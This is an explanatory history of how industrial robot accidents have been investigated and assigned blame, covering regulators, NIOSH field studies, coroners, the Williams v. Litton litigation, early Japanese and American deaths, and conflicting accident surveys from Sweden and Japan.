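# How industrial robot injuries have been investigated and blamed, from 1979 to 2026

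## What a robot accident is and who investigates it

An industrial robot is a mechanical arm that people can reprogram to move parts, tools or materials in different sequences. Factories use them to weld, paint, load other machines and stack goods. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) manual for its inspectors, cites an industry estimate that workplaces worldwide had more than two million of these robots at the end of 2018. A conventional robot has no sensor to stop it when a person steps into its path, so factories put it behind a fence. The typical accident happens when somebody is inside the fence and the arm can still move.

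A robot accident is an event in which the arm, the tool or part it carries, or a machine working with it injures someone. Deaths are few. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace*, an overview by the US government's research institute for workplace safety, gives 41 in the United States from 1992 to 2017. An accident can happen without anything breaking, and none of the four example accidents in OSHA's chapter begins with a failed part. In one, a worker programming a robot did not expect a motion that the program contained. In another, a colleague tripped a power switch while a maintenance worker had a hand near the arm. When a robot moved as its program and signals directed, investigators have no broken part to start from, and the cause they identify depends a good deal on who is investigating.

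### Inside a robot cell

A robot cell consists of a robot and its tooling, surrounding machines, fences and controls. In a cell that stacks cartons on pallets, for example, the robot is an arm with electric motors at its joints and a gripper at its wrist. Engineers call the gripper, or any other tool mounted there, an end-effector. One conveyor brings cartons in, and another carries full pallets to a wrapping machine. A steel fence surrounds this equipment, and its gate has an interlock, a device that stops the robot, or keeps it from starting, while the gate is open. A cabinet outside the fence houses the controller, the computer that runs the program, reads the sensors and drives the motors. A cable connects the controller to the teach pendant, a hand-held panel for moving and programming the arm.

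The work envelope is the space that the robot's moving parts can reach. It is usually larger than the space the arm moves through in an ordinary cycle, so a worker who has watched the arm all morning may assume that the rest of the envelope is safe. OSHA points out that programs often contain movements that occur only rarely, and that one program can call another that runs at a different speed or in a different position. Neighbouring machines add other hazards. Someone tending one machine may be standing within reach of the next, and a stalled conveyor or a stuck clamp can set off unexpected movements even though every component works as designed.

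How people are protected inside the cell depends on why they are there. Nobody should be inside while the robot is running automatically. Guidance from OSHA (1987) describes the usual method of teaching a robot, in which a trained programmer uses the pendant to move the arm through its task step by step. The programmer often has to stand inside the work envelope to see what the gripper is doing, so teach mode limits the arm to 250 millimetres (10 inches) per second, slow enough for most people to step aside. The pendant also has a three-position enabling switch, and the arm moves only while the programmer holds it in the middle position. The arm stops if the programmer lets go or clenches the switch in fright.

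The main protection during maintenance is lockout, in which a worker cuts the machine's power and locks the switch so that nobody can restart it while someone is inside. According to the University of Illinois' *Robotics Safety*, each robot should have its own power disconnect that a worker can lock in the "off" position, and the cell should not restart by itself when the power returns. Workers can't find some faults with the power off. In those cases, OSHA wants the robot in manual mode and warns that some of the safeguards that work during automatic operation may be inactive.

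Clearing a jam falls between production and maintenance. When a carton slips and stops the line, a worker might fix it in thirty seconds by skipping the lockout. OSHA lists time pressure as a source of robot hazards and names overfamiliarity with the machine as the most common human problem. An interlocked gate can make the shortcut look safe. ISHN's *Friskier robots can be riskier robots*, an article in a safety trade magazine, describes an OSHA case from a car-parts plant where opening the gate turned off the robots and rotating tables but did not lock out their energy sources. If someone had reactivated a robot, it could have hit the person in the cage.

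A motionless robot may also be waiting for a signal to move. In another of OSHA's examples, a service worker wiped the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the cell was in automatic mode. Cleaning the reflector restored the sensor's signal, the program resumed, and the arm struck the worker.

Some newer cells have no fence. In a collaborative application, engineers design the task so that a person can share space with the moving robot, and they use sensors or limits on speed and force instead of a barrier.

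### Who controls what

The manufacturer and the integrator are two of the four parties that shape a robot cell. The manufacturer makes the robot, including its joints, controller, pendant, built-in safety functions and manual. It rarely knows what the robot will lift or what will stand next to it. The integrator makes those choices when it designs and builds the cell. It also decides where the fence runs and how the gate works, and connects the robot to the conveyors. OSHA makes the integrator responsible for a written risk assessment before the cell goes into service, which lists every task people will do there, the hazards of each task and the measures against them.

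The employer runs the finished cell. It sets the production targets, trains the staff, writes the procedures and decides whether anyone may alter the fence. OSHA also expects it to check the integrator's work and to keep the cell as it was when it passed its acceptance tests. Employers that build their own cells, as many do, also take on the integrator's duties. The operator, who runs or tends the robot, controls the least, deciding where to stand, whether to open the gate or go around it, and whether to fetch the lock. These are the last decisions before an injury, so they are the easiest for an investigator to see.

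Robot safety standards correct for this by ranking the measures against a hazard. Designers should first remove the hazard, for instance by moving a post against which the arm could crush someone. Where they cannot, they should put guards and protective devices between the hazard and the person. Warnings, procedures, training and protective equipment come last because they depend on people remembering to follow or use them every time, so retraining the operator is a weak remedy wherever a guard was possible. OSHA notes that this order places the burden primarily on manufacturers and integrators, and on the employer last.

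Designers may not assume that everyone follows the manual. If they could, the ranking would still be easy to evade. Foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. The standard example is reaching through a gap to save a few minutes. OSHA's model risk assessment has the design team write down "reasonably expected misuse" in its first step, along with normal operation. When a shortcut was foreseeable, an investigator cannot stop at the fact that a worker took it and has to ask why the cell allowed it.

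### One death, five answers

Suppose the plant is in the United States, and a carton in the stacking cell tips over and blocks a light beam, stopping the arm. This accident is invented, but each element of it has happened somewhere. The operator does not use the gate, because restarting after a gate stop takes several minutes and her supervisor has complained about lost output. She ducks through a gap beside the conveyor, as everyone on her shift does, and pulls the carton away. This clears the beam, so the program resumes and the arm crushes her against a steel post. OSHA's *Robotics* page on hazards mentions a similar die-casting death in 1984, in which a robot pinned a man against a safety pole.

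An OSHA inspector arrives first. Under the *OSH Act of 1970*, the basis of US workplace-safety enforcement, inspectors may enter without delay, examine the machines and question employees in private, and the government may compel witnesses to testify under oath. But inspectors assess only whether the employer followed the rules. Although the Act also requires employees to follow safety rules, it provides for citations only to employers. The government must issue each citation within six months of the violation and name the provision that the employer broke.

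According to OSHA's list of applicable standards, no OSHA rule deals specifically with robots. Inspectors therefore use general rules on machine guarding and lockout, or the employer's "general duty" to keep a workplace free of recognised hazards. Ford's *Our Condolences*, OSHA's page for bereaved families, lists four things the agency must prove under that duty: the employer exposed its own employees to a hazard, the hazard was recognised, it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and there was a feasible way to correct it. Slides from an OSHA presentation list a general-duty citation for a robot that finished an automatic cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail. Industry robot standards are not regulations, but they can help show that a hazard was recognised and that a remedy existed.

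In the carton plant, the inspector finds that the employer left a gap in the guarding and let people clear jams without lockout. This is a finding about compliance, not necessarily about what caused the death. Inspectors may cite violations that had nothing to do with the accident, and they don't cite a dangerous layout if it breaks no provable duty. As Ford explains, OSHA does not base civil penalties on whether someone died, so the fines don't measure the harm. If the employer wilfully broke a standard and the violation contributed to the death, OSHA may refer the case for criminal prosecution. Employers can also contest a citation or negotiate a settlement, which may change the citation's wording.

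A research investigator might come next. NIOSH's *Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) Program* page describes a programme that began in 1982 and that NIOSH runs with partner states. They study only some deaths, and robot-related deaths are one of their current priorities. The investigators are engineers, industrial hygienists and other safety professionals who have no enforcement role and do not determine fault. According to NIOSH, they examine the site, reconstruct what happened before, during and after the event, talk to managers, witnesses and workers, and publish a report that does not name any of them.

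They look for contributing factors, meaning conditions without which the injury would have been less likely or less severe, whether or not anyone was at fault. For the carton plant, these would be the gap, the slow restart, the beam that could set the arm moving again with someone inside, the post, the supervisor's complaints and the habit of the whole shift. Such a report suits prevention well, but it does not weigh the factors against each other, so a reader cannot learn from it whether the gap mattered more than the supervisor. The supply of reports also depends on politics. Layoffs in 2025 affected roughly 90 per cent of NIOSH staff before the government revoked them in January 2026, according to UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!*. *NIOSH Core Functions Face Elimination in FY27 Funding Proposal* (Johnson, 2026) reported that by April a new budget proposal again threatened the institute's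 core functions.

For the *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*, which has counted US work deaths since 1992, Bureau of Labor Statistics staff code each death from documents, without visiting the plant. They record the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the primary source (the object that inflicted the injury) and, where there is one, a secondary source that contributed. They code the operator's death as an internal injury to the trunk, from being caught in running machinery, with the robot as primary source and perhaps the post as secondary. These codes are correct and allow comparison across thousands of deaths, but none of the five records why the gap was there. The Bureau collects about four documents per death on average, and its sources include coroners' reports, OSHA reports and FACE reports, so the census also lacks whatever those investigators left out.

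Coroners and medical examiners treat the cause of death as a medical matter. ASTHO, the association of US state health officials, defines it as the injury or disease that leads to death in an unbroken sequence and without which the person would not have died. In this case, it is a crushed chest. The certificate also gives a manner of death, usually accident, homicide, suicide, natural or undetermined. Coroners and medical examiners would classify this death as an accident, and they don't have to mention fences in either entry.

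English coroners must establish who died, and how, when and where, under the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*. They sit with a jury if they suspect that a reportable workplace accident caused the death. The Act forbids them to word the result so that it appears to decide civil liability, or the criminal liability of a named person. The Chief Coroner, who leads the coroners of England and Wales, takes the view that an inquest may still return "unlawful killing" on the basis of gross negligence or corporate homicide.

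The remaining question, who pays, belongs to the civil courts, though US law largely keeps the employer out of them. An injured employee, or the family of one who died, receives workers' compensation regardless of fault and in return generally cannot sue the employer. This is the exclusive remedy rule, and its exceptions vary by state. The OSH Act expressly leaves compensation law and civil liability unchanged, so an OSHA citation does not by itself open the employer to a lawsuit. The exclusive remedy rule does not ordinarily protect the manufacturer or an outside integrator. The operator's family would therefore sue the company that designed the cell and argue that it should have foreseen people ducking through the gap. The company would reply that the employer tolerated the practice and that the operator knew better. If the family wins, the court will have found that a defective layout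 caused the accident, and in many states the jury also divides the fault by percentages.

The law thus steers each kind of proceeding towards particular parties before anyone has looked at the machine. A hundred such deaths would seem to be caused by employers if we counted OSHA citations, but by the companies that made the robots and built the cells if we counted lawsuits.

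## The first deaths and who answered for them, 1979 to 1989

A machine killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979, and a civil jury held the company that had built it liable. A robot killed Kenji Urada at a Kawasaki plant in Japan in 1981, and a labour bureau found that workers at the plant knew too little about their robots. When a robot killed a die-casting operator in Michigan in 1984, NIOSH attributed the death mainly to the operator. Yet the accidents were similar, in that all three men were within the machine's range of movement, apparently dealing with a fault or cleaning up, when it caught them.

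### Robert Williams and the Ford parts store

Williams, aged 25, was one of three operators of an automated parts store at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock. The store was a five-storey rack where one-ton transfer vehicles shelved and retrieved castings with mechanical arms. Unit Handling Systems, a division of Litton Systems, had designed and built the store. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), Williams entered the third level on 26 January 1979 to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. Most other accounts give the date as 25 January.

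They also differ on why he went in. In one newspaper account the system was giving wrong inventory counts, and in another it was fetching parts too slowly. In the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, he is taking a part out of a bin when the robot's arm hits his head. Whichever version is right, he had gone in to deal with something the system was doing badly, while its vehicles could still move.

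Whether this was the first robot death depends on the definition. The courts called the storage system robotic, but a fleet of vehicles in a rack differs from a reprogrammable arm behind a fence, and NIOSH evidently did not count it. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a note by NIOSH investigators in the CDC's weekly bulletin, described a death in July 1984 as the first documented case in the United States. Eleven months earlier, a jury had awarded $10 million over Williams's death.

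His widow, Sandra Williams, had sued Litton and three other companies. She alleged that Litton had negligently designed, manufactured and supplied the system and had failed to warn her husband of foreseeable dangers inside the storage area. The family argued that the machine had no safety mechanisms and made no warning noise. After two and a half hours, the jury found Litton liable for negligence and breach of an implied warranty. Litton then settled for less than the $10 million, without admitting negligence or accepting that the verdict was proper.

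The exclusive remedy rule kept her from suing Ford. Litton could not expect its damages to be reduced for any fault of Ford's, because until 1995 Michigan law generally made each wrongdoer liable for the whole of a judgment. In an industrial press case recounted in *Downie v. Kent Products, Inc* (1984), the state's Court of Appeals had ordered a new trial partly because the jury had considered the employer's negligence. Litton's only hope of sharing the damages was a separate claim against Ford.

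### Litton's claim against Ford

Litton alleged that Ford had not sent Williams to the training that Litton provided, and that it had let him into the racks with the lockout system off. If both allegations were true, a safety engineer would list them as contributing factors and might well put the lockout first. No court decided whether they were true. Ford argued that Litton had no legal claim even if they were. The trial judge disagreed, but the Court of Appeals sided with Ford in 1987. The state's highest court upheld that decision in December 1989, almost eleven years after the death.

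Litton had two legal ways to pass on the cost. One, contribution, divides a loss among several wrongdoers. Michigan's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961*, as it now reads, gives this right to anyone who is liable in tort with others for the same injury and has paid more than a fair share. An employer that its employee can't sue has no tort liability to share. In the lead opinion in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), Justice Levin wrote that the courts had already held that the exclusive remedy rule freed employers from contribution.

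Indemnity moves the whole loss from one party to another. The ordinary kind protects a party that did nothing wrong but is legally responsible for someone else's act, as a company may have to pay for its driver's mistake. Sandra Williams had accused Litton only of its own negligence, which lawyers call active negligence, so Litton could not claim this kind.

Litton therefore relied on the contract. It argued that Ford had promised to train its employees well and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout was on, and that these promises implied another, to pay for the consequences of breaking them. Levin rejected the implied promise. He reasoned that promising to do something is different from promising to pay a third party's damages if it isn't done, and that inferring one from the other would bring back a liability the legislature had abolished. Litton could have enforced a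 clear written agreement by Ford to cover its losses, even though Litton was itself at fault. Both companies could be expected to know the exclusive remedy rule when they made their contract, and they could have included such an agreement. When Litton asked for a change in the law, Levin repeated the court's position in *Downie* that any change "must await legislative action".

In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, only two of the other six justices joined this reasoning. Three agreed only with the result, and Chief Justice Riley wrote separately to point out a flaw. Under the exclusive remedy rule, an injured worker has to accuse the machine's maker of active negligence or have no case. If that accusation alone bars the maker from indemnity, the maker loses because of a pleading that the compensation system makes unavoidable. Riley wanted courts to read the maker's complaint as well, and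 to ask whether the employer had undertaken a specific task for the maker and whether the worker was now blaming the maker for the employer's failure to do it. Litton would have lost under this test too, because Riley found no such undertaking by Ford.

Riley's objection mattered in practice. In an earlier Michigan case, a worker's arm was caught in a screw conveyor. The maker alleged that it had designed a protective cover and that the employer had insisted on doing without it, and the Michigan Court of Appeals let the maker try to prove that the employer was entirely at fault. In 1987 the same court declared that decision wrong. Riley would have preserved it. Under Levin's opinion, a maker in that position needed a written indemnity clause or had to show that it was being held liable only for someone else's fault.

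Litton thus paid the settlement without help from Ford, for reasons unrelated to how much each company had contributed to the death. The jury's verdict is evidence that the design was dangerous. The later rulings rested on compensation law and a missing contract clause, so they do not show that Ford's training or lockout was adequate. The result would also depend on the decade. The law firm Secrest Wardle (2005) told clients that when Michigan defendants settled and then argued over their shares, the fault of an employer protected by the exclusive remedy rule counted.

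### Kenji Urada at Akashi

A robot killed Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, on 4 July 1981 at the Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi. Kawasaki had built the robot under licence from the American company Unimation, so it was both manufacturer and employer. The labour standards bureau of Hyogo prefecture investigated, and the circumstances became public only in December, after it had finished.

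According to news agency reports at the time, Urada was checking a malfunctioning robot. He jumped over a safety barrier that would have shut off the power if he had opened it, and he apparently started the robot by accident. The arm pinned him against a neighbouring machine. Other workers could not stop it because they did not know how to operate it. The bureau concluded that the workers were not familiar enough with the robots and that the machines were insufficiently regulated. Kawasaki removed the robot and put man-high fences around the two others in the plant.

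Reports of Urada's death soon differed, with some American headlines saying a Tokyo worker had been stabbed to death and other reports saying he had been crushed. Both may describe the same injury, since a robot arm that pushes a man from behind into a machine can stab and crush him. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, appears to have meant Urada when it cited a mechanic crushed in 1981 between a robot and a processing machine. *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*, a 1985 Reuters story in the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that the ILO attributed most robot mishaps to human error. In June 1982 a New Zealand newspaper item, *Beware of robots!*, repeated a London report that a robot in a Japanese car factory "went beserk" and killed a man. The item doesn't name the victim, who may not have been Urada. Nothing in the fuller accounts of Urada's death suggests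 that the robot was out of control.

Specialist Japanese sources complicate the story that Urada jumped a fence to mend a robot. Fujimori's later study of Japan's robot regulations, *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*, describes him as inspecting and servicing faulty equipment around the robot. *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), published by the labour ministry's research institute, includes an anonymous case that closely fits this description. A worker noticed trouble in a shaving machine, a metal-finishing tool that worked in step with a robot. He switched off the link between the two, adjusted the machine by hand and switched the link back on. The robot's arm, which had been idle behind him, extended fully and crushed him between the machines.

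The institute gave neither names nor plants, so the match with Urada is an inference. If it is right, the cause looks different, because Urada had disconnected the robot before he started work and his mistake was to reconnect it while he was still in its path. An investigator would then ask why he could reach that switch from where the arm could hit him. The bureau's criticism of the regulations is also easier to understand, since Fujimori notes that Japan's general safety ordinance had no provisions for industrial robots until the government amended it in 1983.

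### Four Japanese deaths, described twice

American investigators knew the Japanese cases mostly from secondhand accounts. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) took the summaries of four deaths in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* from a 1983 article. Three of the four closely resemble the cases that Kawaguchi and colleagues described in 1982, and that resemblance is the only basis for pairing them in this table.

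| Sanderson and colleagues | Kawaguchi and colleagues | What started the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman climbed a safety fence while the robot was operational, and it pushed him into a grinding machine | No similar case | Not known |
| A man got onto a conveyor to take out a faulty part, and the robot crushed him | The robot was standing still when he climbed up to lift the part away | Probably a limit switch, which a moving object trips |
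| A worker stepped between a planing machine and the robot and restarted it before he was clear | He had just repaired the machine, with the arm waiting behind him | His own switch, which reconnected the robot |
| A colleague started a welding robot while a worker was in its work envelope | The worker had gone in to explain the robot to two colleagues | An operator, who pressed the start button without checking |

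The four summaries include no names or dates, so some of them may describe the same death. The man who climbed the fence resembles Urada in the newspaper accounts, and the man who restarted the robot resembles Urada in the Japanese specialists' accounts.

Sanderson and colleagues found "striking" similarities between the four Japanese victims and the American operator killed in 1984, and thought they might predict future deaths. All five men were experienced and trained. They had entered the work envelope to correct a problem they had noticed, violating safety measures deliberately or not. In each case, the robot struck the man from behind and pushed him against other equipment.

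The last two features are well supported and useful to a designer, but the others are less well supported. In the Japanese version of the welding accident, the victim was showing the robot to colleagues and had no problem to correct, and the person at the start button made the immediate error. Calling the victim a rule-breaker shifts attention from that error to him.

Kawaguchi and colleagues also found that in all three of their cases the robot was motionless when the worker approached, then started unexpectedly. They distinguished an emergency stop from a "condition-waiting stop", in which the robot is still in automatic mode and a signal can set it moving again. The two can look the same to a person standing beside the arm. They attributed the shortcuts to the output lost in an emergency stop, which makes workers more reluctant to press the button on larger production lines. They concluded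 that people should not bear the whole burden of prevention and that robots would have to detect a person's approach and respond safely.

### The die-casting death of July 1984

The first robot death that NIOSH investigated happened at a Michigan company with about 280 employees and 24 die-casting machines, which make parts by forcing molten metal into moulds. Two of the machines had robots. The plant ran day and night, and its employees had been working six or sometimes seven days a week. Sanderson and colleagues called it ironic that the death occurred at a small supplier that had bought a used robot, rather than at one of the big car makers, which used most of the robots.

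Etherton and Collins (1990) added in *Working with robots* that the company had designed the layout and safeguards itself, without help from the robot's manufacturer. The employer was therefore its own integrator. It had fitted a hydraulic Unimate robot into a space where a person used to do the work. The robot took each casting out of the machine, cooled it in a quench tank and placed it in a press that trimmed the edges. The cycle had 27 steps and took about a minute.

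Two horizontal rails, the upper one at waist height, separated the robot from the aisle. They had a gate with an interlock, but there was a 32-inch (81-centimetre) gap between the gate and the die-casting machine, and a 19-inch (48-centimetre) gap between the far end of the rails and the trim press. A steel post four inches thick, which the company called a safety pole, stood inside the rails to stop the arm from swinging into the aisle if the controls failed.

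At about one o'clock on Saturday, 21 July, a 34-year-old operator with 15 years' experience in die casting went inside the rails while the robot was running. He may have climbed them or walked through a gap. He had an air hose, and colleagues guessed that he meant to blow scrap metal off the floor. The back end of the robot, which swings round as the arm turns, trapped him against the safety pole. The robot stalled against his body but, because its programmed movement was incomplete, kept pressing on his chest.

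The operator of the next machine could not see the accident. He heard an air hose hissing steadily for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Workers tried to move the robot off the man with its teach pendant and failed. The director of manufacturing then released him using a second pendant, fetched from another robot. Etherton and Collins estimated that he had been trapped for about 30 minutes. His heart and breathing had stopped, and he died in hospital five days later of the resulting brain damage. The coroner found no visible signs of crushing, and X-rays of his bones and organs were normal. His family refused an autopsy, so the full pathology remains unknown, but the time he spent under pressure probably mattered more than the force of the first contact.

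NIOSH learned of the death from the coroner, through a federal scheme for reporting deaths involving products. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, an epidemiologist, a safety engineer and a mechanical engineer visited the plant on 23 and 24 August, about a month after the accident. They photographed and filmed both automated machines at work. They interviewed the director of manufacturing, several operators, the man who had found the victim, the foreman on duty, the president of the local union, the rescue squads and the city dispatcher. State labour officials had already investigated the death, but NIOSH's accounts do not include their findings.

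### NIOSH's conclusion and its evidence

The team concluded that the major factor "may have been the behavior of the victim", and there was evidence for this. The operator had finished a week's training on the robot on 1 July, less than three weeks before the accident, and the course had warned against what he did. Colleagues had seen him inside the work envelope with the robot running and had told him to stop. According to the CDC note, another employee usually cleaned the floor, with the robot on hold. The operator did not use the interlocked gate, which would have stopped the robot. Sanderson and colleagues conceded that employees sometimes climb over full fences, so a better barrier might not have kept him out either.

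The training had warned the operator to stay out of the work envelope, but according to Sanderson and colleagues, neither he nor the management had noticed that the back of the robot could crush someone against the pole. NIOSH's December 1984 alert, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots*, suggests that he thought this area was safe. He disregarded a general warning, but nobody had pointed out the particular hazard that killed him. The company had created that hazard itself with the pole, which was meant to protect people.

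The gaps weaken the conclusion further. One, next to the gate, was 32 inches wide, about the width of an ordinary door. A worker carrying a hose could easily enter through it without interrupting production, and the victim's colleagues had already seen him inside, so another entry was foreseeable. The warnings NIOSH described in 1984 came from fellow workers, and NIOSH recorded no disciplinary action or change to the cell before the death.

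The operator's behaviour did not determine how long the robot pressed on him either. Sanderson and colleagues mentioned that one American manufacturer already had a system that reversed the arm when it met an unexpected obstruction, but this robot kept pushing until someone moved it. The investigators did not explain why the first pendant failed, although a quicker release might have saved his life. Their 1984 report has no recommendation on how to free a trapped worker.

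NIOSH's design recommendations fit the physical evidence better than its conclusion does. It advised companies to replace rails with fences and warned that free-standing posts could create places where a person might be trapped. In its December alert, NIOSH called the death preventable and put design measures ahead of training and supervision. These measures were interlocked gates, backup sensors, barriers around posts and more clearance around moving parts. The employer also changed the equipment, putting up a six-foot chain-link fence, closing the openings and removing the pole.

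NIOSH's descriptions of the cause also changed. The CDC note lists three possible factors without ranking them: the operator's overconfidence, a rail that was less effective against deliberate entry than against accidental entry, and the failure of everyone in the plant to recognise the danger of the pole. Sanderson and colleagues then again named the operator's behaviour as the major factor. They also speculated that workers might come to treat robots as teammates, noting that the operator had nicknamed his machine "Robby". The nickname is weak evidence of why he entered the robot cell, and they acknowledged that his reason was uncertain.

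NIOSH had no way to decide which factor was the major one. According to the 1984 report, its study was meant to collect data from many similar deaths and rank the factors that increased the risk, which can't be done from a single death. The accident would not have happened if the operator had stayed out, but it probably would not have happened without the pole either, and complete fencing would at least have made it much harder for him to enter. To justify putting behaviour first, NIOSH cited his recent training and the repeated warnings. These show that he should have known better, which bears on how far he was to blame, but FACE investigators are not supposed to determine blame. They are little help in judging how much his decision contributed compared with the layout.

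### The same gaps in 1986

A second death raised the question of whether instruction could solve the problem. On 11 October 1986, a robot killed a 51-year-old operator at a car parts plant. Etherton and Collins reported that he had worked with this robot cell for nine years and had helped to install it. The robot moved starter-motor housings between conveyors and three milling machines. During an ordinary programmed movement, it hit him in the chest, knocked him onto a conveyor and held him there. Colleagues raised the arm with a teach pendant, but he died of asphyxia. As in 1984, the barrier had an interlocked gate and two unguarded openings. Only half of the folding gate had an interlock.

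Ten months earlier, the same robot had hit the same man on the back of the head while he stood between two milling machines, and he had crawled out with minor injuries. In response, his employer added the folding gate and told him again to stop the robot before going in. Nobody could establish why he went in again while it was running.

An investigator could take this as strong support for NIOSH's emphasis on behaviour, since the man had been hurt and still went back. But it also shows that repeating an instruction achieved little while the openings remained. Etherton and Collins wrote that experience was no protection unless employers disciplined workers into using the safeguards, and they addressed most of their advice to supervisors. They also wanted interlocked barriers that workers could not easily bypass, and quoted an American robot standard, published in the year of the second death,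 that already required them.

After that death the employer closed the openings and installed a six-foot fence with an ordinary interlocked gate. It also added measures to help anyone who became trapped, which nobody had done at the die-casting plant as far as the published accounts show. It strung an emergency-stop cord through the cell, put a stop button on the teach pendant and taught people who worked nearby how to operate the robot. A new limit in the program cut the drive power whenever a movement took too long, so the robot would not keep pushing against someone it had pinned.

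## The first accident surveys and their conflicting causes, 1977 to the mid-1990s

NIOSH hoped to study many robot deaths and rank the factors behind them, but in 1984 it had only one to study. Researchers in Sweden and Japan had been collecting data on robot accidents since the 1970s, and their figures suggested different causes. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety Principles for Industrial Robots* (2011), an online article based on a 1998 edition, Japanese investigators attributed more than half of robot accidents to faults in the control system's electronic circuits and less than a fifth to human error. The article concludes that designers must prevent accidents that begin with a fault in the system, because careful behaviour cannot. American investigators cited Japanese research for nearly the opposite view. In their paper on the 1984 die-casting death, Sanderson and colleagues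 called unauthorised entry an important factor in 18 Japanese robot accidents.

Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers counted different things as accidents, and because their tables changed when other people copied them.

### Fifteen accidents in Sweden

Carlsson and colleagues collected the first Swedish figures by questioning 21 branches of the Swedish Metal Workers' Union. Jones (1986) describes their survey in *A Study of Safety and Production Problems and Safety Strategies*, a London doctoral thesis that reviews most of the early surveys. The branches reported 15 accidents: seven in 1976, seven in 1977 and one in the first half of 1978. The union's members worked with about 270 robots.

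The 270 robots had 15 accidents in two and a half years, or one for every 45 robot-years. The Swedish researchers thought this rate was low. Kawaguchi and colleagues, at Japan's industrial safety institute, thought it was high, because even power presses, the machines with the worst record in Japan, had only one accident a year for every 50 machines, but they warned that conditions in the two countries differed. Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, a report for NIOSH, repeated the comparison but left out the warning and the fact that the presses were Japanese.

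Fifteen accidents are too few to distinguish a rate of one per 45 robot-years from one per 50. If accidents happen at random, a true rate anywhere from about one per 27 to one per 80 robot-years could easily produce 15 of them. The calculation also assumes that all 270 robots were running throughout. The survey did not record how many people worked with the robots or for how long, so the rate does not measure the risk to a worker.

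The accounts also give different causes for the same 15 accidents. Jones describes the usual accident as a robot trapping a worker who is inside the barrier. Helander and Karwan name "pushing the wrong controls" as a common cause. Kawaguchi and colleagues list four typical accidents: someone casually approaches a robot during automatic operation, a robot malfunctions and hits someone, someone presses the wrong button in manual operation, or the tool on the arm cuts someone. Depending on which account they read, engineers could conclude that robots needed better fences, control panels or electronics.

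Later Swedish studies had more cases. Backström and Harms-Ringdahl found 29 robot accidents from 1979 to 1981 and calculated a rate of one per 100 robots a year, which they admitted was too low because reports were missing. Carlsson then analysed 36 accidents from 1979 to 1983, which almost certainly include those 29. The injured person was adjusting something during operation in 14 of the 36 accidents, and was repairing or programming the robot or doing similar work in 15. Two people had moved up against a robot, and the other five accidents were miscellaneous. Two-thirds of the injured were operators or people working nearby, rather than specialists who dealt with stoppages or taught others.

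Carlsson said that the most common cause was adjusting material by hand near an arm that had "no protective screen or guard". This describes both what the worker was doing and what the cell lacked, and a survey that recorded only one cause would have omitted one of them.

It isn't clear how many of the 36 accidents involved robots. Helander and Karwan wrote that 28 of them involved "manual manipulators", mainly used to move material, and doubted that the results applied to robots. Sanderson and colleagues described the same 28 machines as robots that manipulated parts, and Jones reported that simple pick-and-place robots had by far the most accidents.

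### Eighteen Japanese cases

In its note on the die-casting death, the CDC attributed 11.2 per cent of robot injuries in Japan to unauthorised entry, citing a paper that the Japanese safety engineer Sugimoto gave at a conference in Tokyo in 1977. The figure comes from a survey of 18 cases, so it represents two people.

The people in the 18 cases were probably not injured. Sugimoto co-wrote the 1982 report by Kawaguchi and colleagues, which gives the same percentages and describes the cases as near accidents. The cases came from a questionnaire by Japan's robot industry association, which found only four actual injuries: a trapped finger, a cut from a thin steel sheet, a bruise from a moving arm, and a cut head when an arm malfunctioned during adjustment. Helander and Karwan also call the 18 cases near accidents, but Jones calls them accidents, Sanderson and colleagues call them accidents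 that resulted in injury, and the CDC note describes them as injuries.

The description of the causes changed as well.

| Cases | Kawaguchi and colleagues | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Robot or nearby machine malfunctioned in normal running | Much the same |
| 2 | Person carelessly approached the robot | Unauthorised person within the work area |
| 6 | Robot or nearby machine malfunctioned during teaching or testing | Much the same |
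| 3 | Malfunction under manual control | Erroneous robot movement |
| 3 | Malfunction during inspection, adjustment or repair | Human error |
| 2 | Other | Other |

A careless person can still be authorised to be beside a robot. Nothing in the Japanese table suggests that the two people who approached the robot were unauthorised.

The six cases under manual control or during inspection and repair matter even more. The Japanese table describes them with a word that normally means a machine's malfunction. Yet Kawaguchi and colleagues also wrote that robot faults and human causes were about equal, which is true only if these six were human mistakes. In that case, people and equipment each caused eight of the near accidents. If the word has its normal meaning, equipment caused 14 and people caused two. Jones divides the six equally, which gives 11 caused by equipment and five by people. The same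 18 events can therefore support the view that robots are unreliable or that people and robots are equally to blame. None of these counts makes unauthorised entry a leading cause.

The CDC note also gives a Swedish figure of 5.1 per cent, citing Carlsson, but no whole number of cases out of 36 produces that percentage. The nearest category is probably the two people who moved up against a robot, who make up 5.6 per cent. The note does report that programming or repair accounted for the largest share of the injuries in both countries. The surveys are fairly consistent in finding that people get hurt when they are doing something other than watching the robot run, but they differ on why.

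### What counted as unauthorised

A worker's entry into a robot's area is unauthorised only if the area has a boundary and the job can be done from outside it. Helander and Karwan spent six days interviewing and watching operators at a factory where robots welded frames for computer cabinets. The operators worked close to the arm when they cleaned the welding tip, which they did about 30 times a day. The cell had no safety gates or pressure-sensitive mats, and the factory had no lockout procedure. The painted lines on the floor showing the limits of the robot's movement had faded.

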